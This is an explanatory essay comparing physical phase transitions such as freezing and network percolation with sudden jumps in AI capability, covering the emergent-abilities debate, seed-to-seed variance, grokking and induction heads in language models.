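# Phase transitions as an analogy for sudden jumps in AI capability

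## Phase transitions in physics and how the comparison reached AI

A phase transition is a change in the overall state of a large system, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetism in heated iron, that happens at a definite value of some condition. Physicists developed the concept for matter, in which enormous numbers of atoms or molecules interact. Computer scientists borrowed it for AI in the 1980s, at first for search programs and later for neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers to fit data. If AI systems gain abilities as suddenly as water freezes, a small increase in their size or training could bring a large change in what they can do, with little warning. People watching the trend would see the change coming if it happened gradually.

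### Freezing

Water in a freezer normally cools to about 0 °C, then stays at that temperature until it has all frozen, even though it is still losing heat. The heat it loses while freezing is called latent heat. This comes to about 334 joules per gram, roughly what a gram of liquid water loses in cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C. During freezing, ice and liquid water coexist at the same temperature, and losing more heat only turns more of the liquid into ice.

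Physicists call this a first-order transition. In *Emergence*, a survey of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) characterises these transitions by a jump in properties such as density and entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system can have). Water, for example, expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes, without passing through any density in between.

Clean water can also stay liquid well below 0 °C, in small droplets down to nearly −40 °C. Ice crystals start small, and a small crystal has a lot of surface for its volume. Making the surface takes energy in proportion to the square of the crystal's radius, while turning liquid into ice releases energy in proportion to the cube. Below a certain radius, growing takes more energy than it releases, so the crystal tends to melt. Once a chance fluctuation or a speck of dust gets a crystal past that radius, the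 rest of the droplet freezes very fast. A droplet that suddenly freezes at −10 °C does so because the first viable crystal happened to form then, not because −10 °C is a special temperature.

### Percolation

Other transitions involve no latent heat and no coexisting phases. The easiest to work through is percolation, the appearance of one connected cluster that spans a large system. In a network of *N* nodes, suppose each pair is linked at random with the same small probability π, so that a node has *c* links on average. The links may form only small clusters, or one giant cluster may hold a fixed share *S* of all the nodes however large the network gets.

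*Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) gets the answer by picking a node and asking how it could lie outside the giant cluster. Every other node must fail to connect it. Either there is no link to that other node, or there is a link but the other node is itself outside. For any one of the others, the chance of such a failure is 1 − π*S*. All *N* − 1 of them must fail, so 1 − *S* = (1 − π*S*)^(*N*−1), and as *N* grows with *c* held fixed, the right-hand side approaches exp(−*cS*). That gives

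*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*).

*S* = 0 always satisfies this equation. Starting from *S* = 1 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side shows whether there is another solution. With *c* = 0.9, the values are 0.59, 0.41, 0.31, 0.24 and so on, falling toward zero. With *c* = 1.5, they are 0.78, 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 and so on, settling at 0.58. The outcome changes at *c* = 1 because the right-hand side is close to *cS* for small *S*, and repeated multiplication by *c* shrinks a number only if *c* is below 1.

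| Average links per node, *c* | Share in the largest cluster, *S* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 |

In a typical simulation with a million nodes, the largest cluster had 168 nodes when there were 400,000 links (*c* = 0.8, since each link has two ends) and 309,433 nodes when there were 600,000 (*c* = 1.2). The second cluster contains about 0.31 of all nodes, which matches the share the equation gives for *c* = 1.2.

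Just above the threshold, *S* is about 2(*c* − 1), so it rises from zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly. Physicists call such a transition continuous. It is still sharp in the sense that there is an exact value of *c* below which the giant cluster does not exist.

### Telling a transition from a steep curve

The control parameter is the condition that an experimenter varies. For freezing, it is temperature. For the random network, it is *c*, which *Introduction to graphs* notes is a feature of the network's own structure, whereas temperature and pressure are imposed from outside. The order parameter shows which phase the system is in, because it is near zero in one phase and clearly above zero in the other. *The structure and function of complex networks* uses *S* as the order parameter.

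These transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems. At exactly *c* = 1, the largest cluster grows only as *N* to the power 2/3, so its share of the network shrinks as *N* to the power −1/3. That share is on the order of a tenth for a thousand nodes, a hundredth for a million and a thousandth for a billion. A plot of *S* for a thousand nodes therefore has a rounded bend instead of the sharp corner of the infinite case, and the bend tightens as the network grows. A glass of water holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding at 0 °C is too small to notice.

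A crossover is a rapid but smooth change that does not get sharper as the system grows. When a solution of a small protein is warmed, the fraction of unfolded molecules can rise from almost none to almost all within a few degrees, and the plotted curve looks a lot like a phase transition. But in a dilute solution each molecule unfolds more or less independently, so a larger volume of the same solution gives the same curve.

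A steep curve measured at one system size is weak evidence of a phase transition, because a transition rounded by finite size and a crossover can look identical at that size. To tell them apart, researchers have to repeat the measurement at several sizes and check whether the rise keeps getting steeper and approaches a fixed threshold as the system grows.

### What Anderson argued

People who apply these ideas outside physics most often cite *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on a different subject. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can use them to work out how large collections of particles will behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental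 as the search for the laws themselves. His best evidence was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, which took physicists about 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

Anderson's claim is about novelty, and his own examples show that something new can appear gradually. An ammonia molecule is a lopsided pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on one side of three hydrogens. The underlying laws favour neither side, and the nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, so the lopsidedness averages out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps the handedness it was made with. As the molecules get bigger, a lasting asymmetry that is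 not in the laws gradually appears.

Anderson also wrote that very large systems undergo "mathematically sharp" transitions, but his argument against constructionism does not depend on them. McKenzie, who likewise defines emergence by novelty, argues that novelty and discontinuity can each occur without the other. On his account, boiling brings a jump in density but nothing qualitatively new, since a liquid can also become a gas without any jump by following a suitable path through higher pressures and temperatures. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. Anderson was cautious about applying his ideas outside physics, allowing that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in biological and cultural ones.

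In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a related criticism of AI researchers, many of whom use "emergence" to mean an unexpected jump in a test score. In the study of complex systems, they write, the word means that a system can now be described in a new and simpler way. For example, fluid dynamics can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules. This is emergence whether or not anything happened abruptly. A program that works only once its last component is in place will improve suddenly when somebody adds that component, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergent.

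They are right about the usage, I think most physicists would agree, but the complaint settles less than it might seem to.

A developer whose system suddenly gains a dangerous skill has the same problem under either definition. But under the stricter definition, concluding that the network has reorganised internally requires evidence beyond a jump in scores.

### From search programs to language models

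The prediction that AI systems would show phase transitions dates from 1987, when Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg applied the physics of large systems to the AI of their day. According to Stefik and Price's summary in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2024), AI systems and models of cognition would change suddenly once their connectivity passed a critical value, largely regardless of local details. Huberman and Hogg illustrated this with percolation, using the example of water spreading through a network of channels.

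Their basic model is a tree of processes, which Luu (2017) explains step by step in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. Each process triggers *z* others on average, so the expected size of the whole tree is 1 + *z* + *z*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *z*) when *z* is below 1. The expected size is 2 processes at *z* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it becomes infinite at *z* = 1. Limiting the tree to a fixed number of levels smooths the transition. Raising *z* from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the expected size from 6.5 to 16 with 10 levels, and from 10 to about 138,000 with 100 levels.

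Huberman and Hogg applied this to heuristic search, in which a program looks for a goal among branching possibilities and uses a rule of thumb to discard bad branches. If each point has *b* branches and the rule fails to discard a bad one with probability *p*, then *z* = *bp*. With ten branches and *p* = 0.09, the program examines about five points for every step along the correct path. If *p* rises to 0.11, the work grows exponentially with the length of the path. A small change in the rule's accuracy can therefore determine whether a long search is feasible.

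With Jeff Shrager, the two also simulated networks in which activity spreads from node to node. The fraction of active nodes rose past the predicted threshold, and fluctuations grew near it, as expected near a continuous transition. But these networks had only 100 nodes, and the rise was visibly rounded. The case for a true transition rested on the mathematics of infinite networks. Luu finds the result unsurprising because the models closely resemble percolation. The limitation was familiar at the time. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (1987), Chover proved that transitions exist in certain infinite networks but warned that their finite counterparts might have none in the classical sense.

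The idea proved useful in the study of hard puzzles. Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*, described how the hardest combinatorial problems cluster at a critical ratio of constraints to variables. With few constraints, a solution is easy to find, and with many, it is easy to show that none exists. The change between the two grows more abrupt as problems get larger, which distinguishes a phase transition from a crossover. None of this work concerned systems that acquire skills by learning.

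In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took up Anderson's theme in an essay on the future of AI. He called any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase "emergence", and kept "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium is a sharp case, because a little of it does nothing special but enough of it, packed densely, sustains a nuclear reaction. The threshold, as in Huberman and Hogg's tree, is where each splitting atom sets off one more on average. Economic specialisation is a gradual case. In small populations nearly everyone has to find food, and as communities grow, more people can do something else.

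Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends is an unreliable guide to future AI because the trends keep breaking. His main examples included the rise of machine learning once data storage became cheap, and of deep neural networks once computers became fast enough. He counted both among four "phase transitions", although they took years and fit his own description of gradual emergence better. The examples are therefore better evidence that AI changes in new ways than that it changes suddenly. He also conceded that his list probably suffered from selection bias. That same year, Jason Wei and colleagues applied the term "phase transition" to abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack.

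A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training computation is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39, while a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow, and researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. A simple scaling law makes the loss proportional to *N* to the power −α, where *N* is the number of parameters. With α = 0.08, a model ten times larger has a loss about 17 per cent lower, and the curve has no threshold.

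The physical terms are awkward to map onto an AI system. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) describe training time or model scale as the counterpart of temperature, and accuracy on new examples as the counterpart of magnetisation. Krakauer and colleagues object that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a mass of interdependent text, interdependent parameters, or both.

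Another difficulty is that a plot of ability against model size uses size as the control parameter, so size can't be varied separately. In percolation, *c* and *N* are separate, so one can hold the links per node fixed and enlarge the network to see whether the curve sharpens. To run the same test on a neural network, researchers have to vary something else at several network sizes. One candidate is the share of connections left in place. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) reduced this share in trained networks until performance collapsed. Another candidate is the share of the available data used for training.

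## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

### Thresholds in model size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They write that scores for such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a critical size, then rise well above that level. They call this change a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg. Much of their evidence comes from few-shot prompting, where a model reads a few solved examples of a task and then tries to solve a new one without further training.

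Arithmetic is a well-known example of a sudden jump. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came in several sizes, and the small ones scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ training operations.

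Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is probably the most instructive example of an ability appearing suddenly. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault and proposed building a different kind of model. This turned out to be unnecessary, because Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design, though only in its largest version, which had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

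These thresholds are out of date. Three-digit addition stopped being a useful way to compare leading models long ago, although *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the leading models of 2025 still made more addition errors as the numbers got longer.

Even in 2022, the model size at which an ability appeared varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this, and they say that the threshold for an ability is not permanent. This weakens the comparison with freezing, since pure water at a given pressure has one freezing point.

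Model size may be the wrong control parameter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, scores stayed near chance until the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value, which was about the same for all three sizes.

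### How a metric can produce a jump

A score can leap while the model underneath improves steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this accounts for many of the reported cases. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and that *p* rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has *L* tokens, the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are independent, then accuracy is about *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

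| Chance of getting each token right, *p* | Perfect answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the average number of errors from five to one, but the model still fails about two times in three if only perfect answers count. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 is less than a quarter as large an improvement, yet it increases the share of perfect answers by 55 percentage points. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, errors are not really independent.

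Smooth improvement on each token fits the most famous jump rather well. Berti and colleagues give GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If a model gets each of an answer's *L* tokens right with probability *p* = exp(−loss), its accuracy is exp(−*L* × loss). If the loss on these sums is also inversely proportional to model size, with the constant chosen to match the smallest model's 1 per cent, this formula gives 12 per cent for the middle model and 85 per cent for the largest without including any threshold.

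The inverse rule, however, was chosen after the scores were known, so it was fitted to them and did not predict them. It also implies that the loss on sums falls by 90 per cent for every tenfold increase in size, compared with about 17 per cent under the scaling law for ordinary text in the earlier example. So the improvement may be smooth, but it is much faster than the general trend, and the metric does not explain why.

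The formula describes what physicists call a crossover, a smooth change. Under the same inverse rule, a model has to grow about 22-fold to go from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy, whether the answer has 2 tokens or 200. Longer answers shift the rise to larger models but don't make it steeper on the usual logarithmic scale of size. The rise can still look like a jump because developers train models at only a few sizes. PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and on a smooth curve of this kind, accuracy could rise from 10 to about 75 per cent between one version and the next.

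### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They had four sizes of the model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the model grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual. They also generated more test problems, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will most likely score zero on a hundred sums. With the extra problems, every model in the family scored above chance.

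The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If jumps reflected something about the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 per cent fell under just two metrics, exact string match, which requires a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps they had picked out disappeared.

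That analysis is suggestive, but the 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the benchmark those two metrics score. Schaeffer and colleagues also set a high bar for a jump. They divided the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring model sizes, and Berti and colleagues object that they required a ratio above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. But some results will look abrupt by chance, because more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

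For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. In another experiment, networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement appeared sudden when a trial counted as correct only if every character in a set was right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

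The argument that sudden jumps come from the scoring rule is also weaker for multiple choice than for long answers. A small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one on a single question. But a test has hundreds or thousands of questions, and if they flip at different model sizes, the average score still rises gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

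Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had "debunked" the earlier work.

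### What survives a change of metric

Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this in their 2022 paper, where they warned that scoring by exact match can make small, accumulating improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat. But they could not use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply. They also noted that the lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks where the answer has only one step.

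The following year, Wei defended exact match in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that people usually want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and he saw little use in deciding how much credit 37 should get. This is a fair point about usefulness, but Schaeffer and colleagues' claim was about what causes the jump, and it can be true even if exact match is the right thing to care about.

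Another objection is that token edit distance ignores the size of a numerical error. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model answers 2724 instead of 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer needs only one correction, but it is off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands arithmetic. But the *p*^*L* argument only requires the chance of getting each token right to rise smoothly, and edit distance tracks that chance reasonably well.

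Jumps in the loss are stronger evidence against the argument, because it assumes that the loss changes smoothly. Wei showed that on one BIG-Bench task, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink that breaks its earlier trend. He also showed that scores with partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as strict scores. The partial-credit results need some care, since a metric can give partial credit and still be abrupt. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, depends on matching sequences of up to four words. Schaeffer and colleagues note in an appendix that it can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because the answer contains no four-word sequence.

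Berti and colleagues cite further results on both sides. Du and colleagues still saw sudden gains on two exam-style benchmarks when they used the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps. Sun and Wang looked at thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found continuous curves with no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, though some curves bent downwards at large sizes. A leaderboard mixes models with very different designs and training data, so if each family of models jumped at its own size, the combined curve could easily look gradual.

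### Why scores remain hard to predict

If the jumps were only an effect of measurement, researchers might hope to forecast them with a better measure. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who objected that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. CSET adds that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after the jumps were discovered.

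A year later, Schaeffer returned to the problem with a different team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced each score back to the probabilities used to compute it. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, correlates closely with training computation. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. The next scoring step compares the correct answer with the other options, and after it only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that strong. Scoring by accuracy, which depends only on whether the most probable option is correct, weakened the correlation further.

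Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the right answer on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets all of the 0.6, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, and these changes do not cancel out when averaged over many questions. The Brier score, a continuous metric, has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting.

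*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, gives another reason why success on tasks with many steps is hard to predict. It compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. A forecaster who knows the height of the hurdle can work out when she will start to clear it. For much real work, especially long chains of reasoning, nobody knows in advance which component skills a task needs or how good each has to be. Barak concludes that even someone who could forecast a larger model's loss exactly may not be able to tell which new tasks it will solve.

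Researchers have made some progress in predicting what models will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 language models on twelve benchmarks, which found a correlation of about −0.95 between the models' error in predicting text and their benchmark scores. It also describes work that trains small models further on a task to estimate where larger ones will begin to succeed. The strong correlation among existing models is encouraging, but predicting the size at which a new ability will appear would be a stronger result.

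### Training the same model many times

Nearly all of these plots show one training run at each size. A run depends on its seed, which sets the network's random starting values and often the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on sums of up to 35 digits, 200 times at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. The plot of accuracy against size showed a sudden jump with some seeds and was close to a straight line with others, although the data and settings were the same.

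At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, except for an abrupt step between two and three layers. Even a gradual increase can produce a jump in scores. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failures score zero. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average score rises only from 36 to 54 per cent, but the most common score goes from zero to 90. Anyone who trains only one model at each size will probably see a jump like the one in the most common score.

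Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the runs still formed clusters. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, so strict scoring did not cause the two groups.

They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, using the half-billion-parameter version. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some runs remained near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent,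 all 80 runs scored at about that level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level at 10 per cent. For the smaller model at 10 per cent, the loss on the exam also split into clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (*p* < 0.001).

The successful runs had mainly learned to answer in the required format. A run that scores zero on a four-option exam does worse than guessing because it isn't choosing an option at all. Resetting two parts of a trained model is also a rough substitute for training it from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much luck is involved in the largest models.

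Still, both views need correcting. Wei and colleagues treated the model size at which an ability appears as a threshold, but in these experiments that size depends partly on luck, and some runs succeed at sizes well below the one where success becomes typical. Schaeffer and colleagues expected continuous measures to turn jumps into smooth curves, but here the gap between successful and failed runs remains. The chance of success changes gradually, though not always. In a third experiment, on English grammar, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when sentences that favour the correct rule reached a tenth of the relevant training data.

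Results that fall into two groups, with shifting odds of landing in each, resemble water droplets below 0 °C. Some droplets are frozen and some are still liquid, and more are frozen at lower temperatures. The Qwen2.5 experiment comes close to the test for a phase transition because it varies the share of exam questions at two model sizes. The change came at a much smaller share in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to tell a phase transition from a crossover.

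## Do single models change suddenly during training?

To see how a single model acquires an ability, researchers save copies of the network at intervals during training (checkpoints) and test each one. Comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show this. A single run can have well over a hundred checkpoints, so the gaps between them are much smaller than those between PaLM's three sizes.

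### Grokking

The best-known sudden change within a training run comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of such operations. Their main example was division modulo 97. The network trained on half the table and had to predict the rest. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

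The network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the parameters. But it had only memorised them, and its accuracy on the unseen half of the examples was still at chance. That accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues called this late change "grokking". The rise looks sudden on their graph because the time axis is logarithmic, but it took up most of the training steps.

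Less data makes the delay longer. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, accuracy on the seen and unseen entries rose more or less together.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network does during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and reconstructed its algorithm from its parameters.

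The network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number *a* by the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the sines and cosines for *a* and *b* into those for *a* + *b*. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 when *c* is right.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies and added up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would get 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

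Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track it through training with two new measures. For the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the network's output except the five frequencies. If this loss is low, the algorithm works by itself. For the excluded loss, they deleted only those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples. If this loss is high, the network no longer relies on memory. The run had three stages, which they timed in epochs, or passes through the training data:

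| Stage | Epochs | Internal measures | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, probably drives the change. The algorithm produces correct answers with smaller parameters than a memorised list needs, so weight decay favours it. Performance on unseen pairs improves only when the network loses the memorised answers.

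The loss on unseen pairs also drops abruptly, so pass/fail scoring did not create this jump. But the algorithm had been growing steadily for thousands of epochs before the drop. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive measures of such growth from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the drop would come.

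*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, while the generalising circuit needs about the same weights however many there are, so training favours the generalising circuit once there is enough data. This account correctly predicted that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on too little data. That result suggests that the amount of data determines which circuit the network ends up relying on, with training time affecting when it gets there.

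Grokking requires training on a small set of examples repeated many times, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on five-digit sums that almost never repeated. The gap in performance between seen and unseen examples disappeared, but the loss still fell in bursts as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. Limited data therefore explains why improvement on unseen examples is delayed in grokking, but it doesn't explain why the improvement is sudden.

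### Induction heads

Language models change abruptly early in training, when they form induction heads. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text contains "A B" and, further on, another "A". A previous-token head marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "B" carries the mark "A". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "A" finds the position with that mark and copies its token, which makes "B" more likely as the next token. This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

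*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how these heads formed in 34 transformers. It measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4, which means the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, even in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise.

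The change also appears as a bump in the overall loss, which averages over so many tokens that most new skills wouldn't show up in it. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

There is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. One-layer transformers cannot chain two heads together, and they never show the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models did improve, and deeper ones improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the only evidence was that the heads and the improvement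 appeared at the same time, based on about 15 checkpoints. Some other new ability, such as combining the work of several layers, could have produced both.

Olsson and colleagues suggest comparing the change to melting ice. How abrupt it is depends on the measure. The amount of training data the model has seen doubles during the change, but in a large model this takes only 1 or 2 per cent of the whole run.

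A jump of this kind can occur in a small system and without any discontinuity. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to a minimal transformer in which three numbers account for the induction head. One controls how strongly the model outputs what it has retrieved, another how well it matches the current item to earlier ones, and the third how well it looks back one position. Training adjusts all three smoothly. The output strength grows first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context that includes the right answer. The matching develops slowly, because it depends on a weak signal from the untrained first layer. Once both are in place, the third number receives a large training gradient and rises quickly.

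In Muşat and colleagues' analysis, smooth equations in three variables produce a long plateau followed by a rapid improvement. They proved that the total wait for that improvement grows with the square of the number of items in the context, so doubling the context makes the wait about four times as long.

### Random timing in larger models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number.

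The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and above, while some smaller models never did. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found that runs of the same size split into successes and failures. If each run jumps at its own time, the failures may be runs that ended before they jumped, and larger models may fail less often because they tend to jump earlier.

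Measuring the probability of the right answer captures partial progress, but it can still exaggerate a change. If the odds of the right answer grow at a steady exponential rate from 1:150 to 150:1, the probability rises from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, with most of the rise in the middle. In Pythia, though, the rise often happened between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, in runs of 143,000 steps, so the growth of the odds probably sped up too.

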